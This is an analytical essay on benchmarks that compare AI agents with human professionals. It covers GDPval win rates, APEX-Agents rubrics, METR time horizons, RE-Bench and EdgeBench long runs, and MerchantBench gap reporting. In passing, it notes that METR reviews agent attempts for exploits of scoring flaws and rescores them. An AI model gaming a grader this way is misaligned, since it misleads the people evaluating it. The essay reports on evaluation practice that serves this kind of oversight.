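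Judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's, by 60% to 26%, but it is unclear how good the professional's work was. Each task has one reference deliverable, made by the person who wrote the task and so knows exactly what the request means. The selection was also strict, which suggests that the references are better than average work. But someone producing a file for a benchmark doesn't risk losing a client. OpenAI says the task writers were well compensated, but Brand and Burnham could not find out how much they earned, and worry that weak incentives may have made the tasks less realistic.

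As with the freelance projects, second attempts by other professionals would largely show whether the model does better than a typical colleague. It does only if other lawyers and nurses match the reference less than 74% of the time. Second attempts at all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000 before grading, at the paper's average of $361 per task.

Good formatting may also raise win rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, and did worse on plain text. The article suggests that graders favor tidy layout even when the content is no better. An OpenAI experiment is consistent with this. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and look for layout faults before submitting. The share of attempts in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to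 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

But this experiment can't separate appearance from substance, because the same instructions told the model to check its files against the request. A grader is also right to mark down a slide with text running off the edge, because it is a worse slide.

Averages also don't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. In the remaining 48% or so, the expert found it acceptable but weaker.

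GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. If such an error cost a firm $20,000 on average and nobody caught it, the expected loss would be about $366 per task, more than the professional's fee. Nobody rated the professionals' deliverables on this scale, so their rate is unknown.

The win-or-tie rate can also understate a model's usefulness. In the same ratings, GPT-5 matched or beat the professional 39% of the time, but if 29% of its losses were unfit for use, about 82% of its output was usable. The share of usable work may matter more to an employer who needs an adequate report quickly.

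### Speed and cost with review

Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.2 produced its outputs more than 11 times as fast as professionals and at less than 1% of the cost. These figures cover only producing the files, which someone then has to check.

The GDPval paper includes an estimate with checking. A professional has the model try the task, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the work personally. The expected time is

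T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the professional's own time and w is the share of attempts that are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues took R from the graders, who needed 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task, and H is 404 minutes. The paper defines w as how often graders prefer the model's work, but its values match the win-or-tie rates. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes and w is 0.39:

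4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work without AI. The table shows how much review and rework reduce the apparent savings. In the last column, the professional keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Speed-up without review | Saving factor on cost without review | Speed-up with one try | Saving factor on cost with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
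|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 | 5,172 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 186 | 1,265 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 161 | 480 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 474 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time or money. Trying the model first saves time only if w is above (M + R) / H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed, so someone who used GPT-4o on these tasks would have been slower than someone who worked without it. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's "11 times" figure implies that the model took at most 37 minutes. With a win-or-tie rate of 71%, the same formula gives a total of about 263 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5.

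The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the professional must redo every losing task from scratch, although nearly half of GPT-5's losses were acceptable. If only the 18% of its outputs that were unfit needed redoing, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.2. The paper also gives two averages for the professional's time on the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes and 9.5 hours, and using the longer one would raise the one-try figure from 1.12 to about 1.2. But the formula does not account for catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Review may also take longer in practice, because the graders had a professional's version to compare with.

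The column for repeated tries is the least reliable because it is calculated as if each new attempt had the same chance of success as the first. In *APEX-Agents*, the benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, every agent attempted every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of its attempts. If each attempt at each task had an independent 24% chance of success, it would have passed about 89% of the tasks at least once, but it passed 37%. An agent that fails a task will probably fail it again, and a professional who keeps resampling would spend hours reviewing similar mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues instead expect retries to go better than this calculation implies, because a person can improve the prompt after each failure and gets faster at reviewing. The agents in *APEX-Agents* got no such help, so a real user's results probably fall between these two cases.

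### A rubric instead of a rival

Other benchmarks of professional work check the agent's answer against a list of requirements instead of comparing it with a competing deliverable. To build *APEX-Agents*, the recruitment company Mercor had professionals simulate 33 projects over five to ten days each, in roles such as partner and analyst, with one person acting as the customer. Each project produced an average of 166 files. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by finding the right material in those files, and one to ten true-or-false criteria for each task. An agent passes a task only if it meets all the criteria.

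An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion separately. It was right on 98.5% of 747 verdicts that experts had also made. Its job is much easier than judging a bathroom design, because it only has to check whether, for example, the answer contains the right price-to-earnings ratio. But it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that were met, so if the errors were independent, about 7% of fully correct answers to a four-criterion task could fail.

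The best score was 24.0% in January 2026 and 30% in February. In late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard for version 1.1 of the test, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6%. Sonnet's score had a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

The starting point was low partly because task writers could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered their drafts, and then make the tasks harder. A score of 24% therefore does not mean that agents could do 24% of an analyst's assignments.

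Part of the rise may also come from the scaffold. In February, Brand and Burnham suspected that the original one held models back because it gave them dozens of special-purpose tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary Python libraries. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) supports their suspicion. Across all 480 tasks, agents that could run shell commands scored higher and used fewer tokens than those with only the application tools.

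There is no human pass rate to compare with the 75.5%. Experts who were new to 96 of the tasks did them from scratch to check that the tasks were feasible, the criteria fair and the time estimates sound, and the reported results are working times and faults. Grading those 96 attempts by the same criteria would have produced a measured human baseline. Professionals working from the same crowded folders might well have missed a criterion on many tasks.

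*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further in removing judgement from the grading. More than 250 experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, in 55 fields from manufacturing to education. A script checks most of the results. For a machine-tool program, it might first test whether the cutting tool would collide with anything, then measure how accurate the finished part is. A collision scores zero however good the rest is. Results that only a model can judge, such as a video clip, go to an AI judge that answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code adds up the answers.

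In June 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. The table shows results for three agents at the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

| Agent | Easiest tier, passed | Middle tier, passed | Hardest tier, passed | All public tasks, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
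| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

An agent passes a task only by earning full credit, and average scores that include partial credit are much higher than pass rates. On the easiest tier, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned an average of 64.7% of the marks but passed 38.1% of the tasks. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in the Claude Code scaffold to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would open specialist software. Opus 4.7 passed only 13.2% of the public tasks in that scaffold, and stronger models may fail for other reasons.

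The newest results are harder to compare. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that the comparison uses partial credit, so it gives little indication of how many tasks either model fully passed. Fable 5.2's score also covers 113 tasks instead of 122, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. The exclusion can't explain the gap, because Fable 5.2 would have had to score about 75 points above its own average on those nine tasks to close it.

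Sun and colleagues report no human score in their main results. An expert completed each project once, which shows that the tasks are possible, but the expert had days or weeks, while the agents had at most five hours per run. A second expert might also fail some of the scripted checks, particularly those with tight tolerances.

### How much of a job the tasks cover

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even top scores would not mean that AI can do the jobs. Each task is a single request with a single answer, so the agent never has to ask the client what they meant, revise a draft after feedback or know the company's policies. GDPval also supplies exactly what the task needs, so the agent never has to work out which files matter.

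They also found problems that will get worse over time. Over half of GDPval's tasks require web research, two of the public ones already depended on dead links, and about 5% are written as if on a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write after that period has ended.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge as limitations that the tasks are precisely specified and involve no interaction, and that they exclude work requiring tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with others. To test how much the specification matters, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things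 you do at work*, an early reading of the results, likewise found the models strongest where the brief, the data and the formatting rules were all provided.

Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about their benchmark. They write that agents able to pass it would be ready for sustained professional work, and that success might begin to show up in the economy. Their tasks are longer and use more realistic software than GDPval's. But they reject any task whose result can't be checked, which favours tasks with clear specifications. For example, they would accept reproducing an existing game exactly but not designing a role-playing game with monsters, which is closer to what most game designers do. Brand and Burnham's objection therefore also applies to this benchmark, though less strongly.

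The benchmarks also cover only part of the range of occupations. GDPval's gold tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, or 14%, though they draw on 25 of 35 skills. According to Sun and colleagues, GDPval covers 16 of their 55 fields, the Remote Labor Index covers 14, and 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13. Their own benchmark covers all 55, which is not surprising because they drew up the list and then recruited experts to fill it.

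*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) is the broadest attempt at this question, mapping 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 occupations. It warns against treating coverage as ability, because even within covered areas, tasks differ so much in complexity that a score doesn't show the limits of an agent's abilities.

The tasks also cover only part of each job. Before writing them, Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that did all the core work perfectly would therefore replace less than half of the working week, although some of those meetings exist only because people do the core work.

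Epoch AI has since tried the kind of test that Brand and Burnham found missing, using its own staff's work. The tasks are ones that staff do regularly, the model has to gather the context itself, and the rubric is based on what Epoch expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. In an earlier and smaller attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, AI had failed every task.

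In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Evidently, agents can pass three quarters of Mercor's tasks and still not meet one employer's standard.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and the people who wrote them also set the standard. Employees know Epoch's preferences for charts and articles, which a model has to infer. Giving the same tasks to a few new hires would show how much of the 35% shortfall comes from being new to the organisation.

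## Tasks measured by how long people take

Mercor timed experts on 96 of its tasks, but only to check its estimates of how long the tasks take. METR uses experts' times to measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent would have a 50% chance of completing.

### From working times to a curve

In January 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks. The 66 shortest take a person one to 30 seconds each and represent single steps in a developer's work. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the remaining five are long research problems from RE-Bench. A program can check the result of every task.

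The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, as in the example of the bookkeepers. The agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits this curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

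Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task from a family of n tasks by 1/√n so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the result.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling (β ≈ 1.0). Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success fall by 0.7, which roughly halves the odds.

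| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallower curve puts it further below the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

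The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty, because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. According to METR, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The people behind the times

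METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. People failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the original study. The agents had no time limit and a generous token limit.

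The 8-hour limit probably helps explain why so few of the longest tasks have measured times. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. Researchers estimated the other 26 lengths, sometimes consulting an expert.

These estimates are rough. METR compared them with measured times for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of about four of the true length. For the time of a single person's successful attempt, the factor is about three. A task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to end up among the longest.

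Other choices shift every task length in the same direction. One of the original study's main authors writes in a METR note that arithmetic means would make the average times about 25% longer. Treating a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would also lengthen them, while hiring top engineers would shorten them. These choices matter less for the trend, because the suite's tasks range from seconds to more than a day. But METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

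METR also recorded people's failures, so researchers can fit the same curve to people. The curve gives METR's own testers a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, meaning that about half of their attempts failed on tasks that took successful testers 98 minutes on average.

METR says that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so their failure rate doesn't mean that a professional engineer has an even chance of failing at an afternoon's work. But a 50% horizon doesn't compare an agent's reliability with people's. An agent with a two-hour horizon already succeeds more often on two-hour tasks than METR's testers did.

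### The published horizons

The table shows estimates that METR published between January and April 2026. The first five rows predate a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
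| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because the agent solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

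A model's measured horizon can also change when the evaluation changes. In the January update, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. METR also switched evaluation software and compared the old and new versions on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did better with the old software by more than chance would explain, possibly because of its scaffold and instructions.

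The new tasks also made the trend steeper, lowering the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raising those for the latest models. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks and has a language model estimate the human times, gives a doubling time of roughly five months. Its agreement with METR supports the claim of rapid exponential growth, but not the horizon estimated for any particular model.

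In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Its 50% horizon would be 16 hours if its curve were as steep as the one in the example, or about 41 hours, longer than any task in the suite, if its curve were as shallow as that of Opus 4.6.

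METR responded with harder tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the update. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. METR staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

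Training may be part of the reason, because developers can use reinforcement learning on any task that a program can grade, and METR's main suite consists entirely of such tasks. The METR author argues that a gradable benchmark will therefore tend to overestimate performance on real work, unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on.

### How people misread the horizon

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is most often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which METR attributes partly to agents writing a program in one go and looking up fewer things.

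A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover every kind of two-hour work. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. An agent that can handle five-hour software tasks might therefore handle only three- to eight-minute tasks of that kind.

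In some collections of tasks, length doesn't predict success. OpenAI found no correlation between a SWE-Lancer job's price and a model's success rate, and the METR author doesn't know why. Completion times in the Remote Labor Index didn't predict success either.

A manager may still be unable to delegate some tasks shorter than eight hours to an agent with an eight-hour horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. On the example curve, success reaches 98% only for tasks of about ten minutes. That figure is only illustrative, because a two-parameter curve can't fit both ends of the data well, and METR says it can't measure very high reliability with its current tasks. Estimating a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

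Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work an agent can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably need it with harder problems, which take a person longer to solve. Forecasts about months or years of work are even more speculative. METR's tasks involve no manager or colleagues, so a "three-year horizon" could mean doing a three-year project with normal feedback or entirely alone. The METR author notes that in one widely cited forecasting model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

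Company data help show how far the benchmark carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% on internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the 35% rate and the 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October. The type of work mattered as much as its length, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

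Naam argues from such data that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and says that extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Both sides of the comparison are unreliable, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and inferred the METR figures from models' scores on a general index of capabilities.

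The two sets of hours may also describe different workers. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the project, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of roughly two to seven. That remainder is still large and is consistent with Witkin's criticism that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges several of these differences in its paper, including that few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

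### Testing the model behind the numbers

In March 2026, METR found that a penalty on steep slopes in its software had made every fitted curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. After correcting this, METR examined how much its other choices affected the results, focusing on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the limit of what the suite could measure.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
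|---|---|
| Standard method, corrected | 12.0 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

In the third row, the agent's 50% horizon falls by three hours even though its results improve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell back to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

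Using one slope for all models avoids much of this problem. METR tested each method by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The shared slope predicted best, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of about 8 hours over the estimate of 12.

To correct for errors in task lengths, METR added extra random errors to the lengths, refitted the curve on 200 altered copies of the data at each error level, and measured how much the horizon changed. It then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. For the most capable models, errors raise the 50% horizon because they make the longest tasks look longer than they are. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain, and it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

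All these alternatives lower the estimate but stay inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was therefore probably below 12 hours, and the top of the interval looks much less plausible than the bottom. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Witkin objects that the intervals ignore uncertainty about the human times. By this rough comparison, that uncertainty matters, but less than the choice of tasks.

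In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian questions the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using the 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

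Horizons doubled about four times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), and about three of those doublings fell within the flat region. Part of the rapid growth from 2023 to early 2025 may therefore reflect which tasks METR happened to have at those lengths.

### Where the agent's curve crosses the human one

The proposal to replace the fixed 50% with the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than METR's testers comes down to finding where the agent's curve meets the human one. With task length d in minutes, the two curves for people and GPT-5 are

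people: p = σ(2.55 − 0.39 × log₂ d)

GPT-5: p = σ(4.1 − 0.58 × log₂ d)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The following success rates come from these formulas.

| Length of task | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 65% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 46% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 21% | 16% |

The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both success rates are a little over a third. This crossing point is about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in the same data.

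The crossing point depends on the difference between the two slopes, so it is unstable when the slopes are similar. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of −0.58, and its curve crossed the human one at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, almost the same as the human slope, and the formula put its crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The proposal warns against taking this number literally. It means only that, on these fits, Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's testers at every practical task length.

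The result also depends on how hard the people tried. METR has said that its testers lacked strong incentives, and the human curve implies that they would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people completed 50% of them, Opus 4.5's crossing point would drop from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with no change in the agents' results.

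By contrast, the forecast date at which agents overtake people at every task length depends less on the choice of human baseline. The proposal's fit put it in 2026 with METR's testers, and at the end of 2026 or in 2027 with stronger testers. The date moves little because the fit assumes that the crossing point grows ever faster until it becomes infinite. That assumption is based on only a handful of models, and the results change with the choice of models, so the date deserves little confidence.

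The task length at which agents and people succeed equally often would be a better basis for comparing them than the length at which agents succeed 50% of the time, but only if researchers had well-paid people attempt the longest tasks.

### Scores that rise with time

METR's curves record whether an agent eventually succeeds. Another design uses a score that can keep improving and tracks it as the agent and the person spend more time. RE-Bench, published in 2024, did this with machine-learning research problems, such as improving a small chat model with reinforcement learning. Its designers chose problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

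The agents did four times as well as the experts at two hours but only half as well at 32 hours. If the ratio fell by the same factor with each doubling of the time, the two would have been level at about 13 hours. Agents of that period could produce a reasonable first solution quickly, but gained less than people from continuing to work.

Agents have since become much better at the RE-Bench problems. METR's suite includes five of them, each with a pass mark. The table shows the four that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, and how Opus 4.6 did on them about three months later.

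| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Working out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

These problems are public, so a model could have seen them during training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects the model is particularly good at tasks that involve optimising a measurable result. A passing score doesn't show whether the agent would now beat an expert with 32 hours, but the problems can no longer distinguish between strong agents.

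METR has since used a harder problem and measured cost instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that amount. The test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

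METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for model fees and computing. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work.

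The pattern is the same as in RE-Bench, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones. But the human baseline is an estimate, which METR calls very uncertain. If early improvements were easier to find than late ones, an average over the project's whole history understates the human effort the next 1% improvement would take today, and the agents' true horizons would be longer. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available.

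*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, focuses on how agents improve over long runs. It has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software engineering, office work, mathematical proofs and games. An office task would take a professional with at least three years' experience about three full days. Across all the tasks, estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours and reach 320.

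Each agent works for at least 12 hours and can submit work along the way. A separate judge, which the agent can't inspect, tests each submission and returns a score or comments. The system also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals without showing the agent those scores. The judge's feedback is similar to what a lawyer gets from a client or a programmer gets from a failing test, whereas GDPval's models received a single request and no feedback on their work.

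The ByteDance team gave each of five models three 12-hour runs at every task, then averaged the scores over all tasks. The averages closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and t is the time worked so far. Suppose an agent's scores approach 60 and it reaches 30 after two hours, with β = 1. It would score about 51 after 12 hours and 58 after 72. Most of the improvement comes early, but the score keeps rising.

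This has the same mathematical form as METR's curve, but it rises with the agent's own working time, while METR's falls with the time a person would need. The two kinds of hours aren't interchangeable. An agent that completed an average EdgeBench task in 12 hours would have worked for about a fifth of the expert's 57.2 hours.

The formula fitted all five models well, and a curve based on the first 6.5 hours closely predicted the rest of a 12-hour run. The formula also held in longer tests of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18. Individual tasks were much less regular, with long periods of no progress followed by sudden gains, so the curve can't predict when an agent will finish a particular job.

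Since RE-Bench, agents' runs have lengthened from hours to days. Agents now gain more from one continuous run than from several fresh starts, so their earlier work evidently helps them later. The ByteDance team estimates that the speed at which agents learn within a run doubles about every three months. In 2024, this kind of improvement during a task was the experts' advantage over agents.

Researchers need hour-by-hour expert scores to tell whether people still overtake AI agents on long time budgets, but the estimate of 57.2 hours per task gives only how long a task takes. One expert attempt at each of the 134 tasks would take about 7,700 hours, three times all the human working time in METR's original study, and would cost about $770,000 at $100 an hour. Having three experts attempt each of 20 average-length tasks would cost about $343,000 and could show where the expert and AI scores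 cross, if they still do.

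## How the gap is reported as models improve

Researchers must choose how to express the difference between an agent's score and a human baseline. From MerchantBench's published averages, a reader can calculate that the best agent scores anywhere from 18% to 160% of the human level, depending on which figures they divide.

### Several gaps from one set of results

Shi and colleagues report that their best agent, Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes scaffold, ended the simulated year with 27.3% of the average net assets of three people. The table compares the agent with the same people on eight other measures, with money in RMB.

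| Measure | Best agent | People | Agent as a share of people | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final net assets | 59,460 | 217,610 | 27% | How much does the owner have at the end? |
| Profit after subtracting the 3,000 start | 56,460 | 214,610 | 26% | How much did the year's work earn? |
| Net assets above the rule-based program's | 34,980 | 193,130 | 18% | How much did judgement add to a simple fixed policy? |
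| Value of sales | 116,760 | 608,060 | 19% | How much did customers spend? |
| Orders | 1,929 | 9,442 | 20% | How busy was the shop? |
| Doublings of the starting money | 4.3 | 6.2 | 70% | How fast did the business grow? |
| Profit per order | 29 | 23 | 129% | How much did a typical sale earn? |
| Profit margin | 46.9% | 35.3% | 133% | How much of the sales money did the shop keep? |
| Profit per tool call | 41 | 26 | 160% | How much did each action earn? |

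An owner choosing between the agent and a person would care most about profit, so 26% is the most useful of these figures. It barely differs from the 27% for final assets because the players started with so little. If they had started with RMB 50,000 and finished with the same assets, the agent would still have 27% of the human total but under 6% of the human profit. With that starting sum, an agent that did nothing all year would have scored 23% on final assets.

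A logarithmic scale measures growth in doublings. The agent multiplied its money by about 20 and people multiplied theirs by about 73, a gap of 1.9 doublings. This measure suits a business that reinvests its profits, because such a business grows by a percentage each month. It also makes the gap look small, although the difference is RMB 158,000. It fits the later part of the year less well, because a shop limited to 50 products can't keep growing just by reinvesting.

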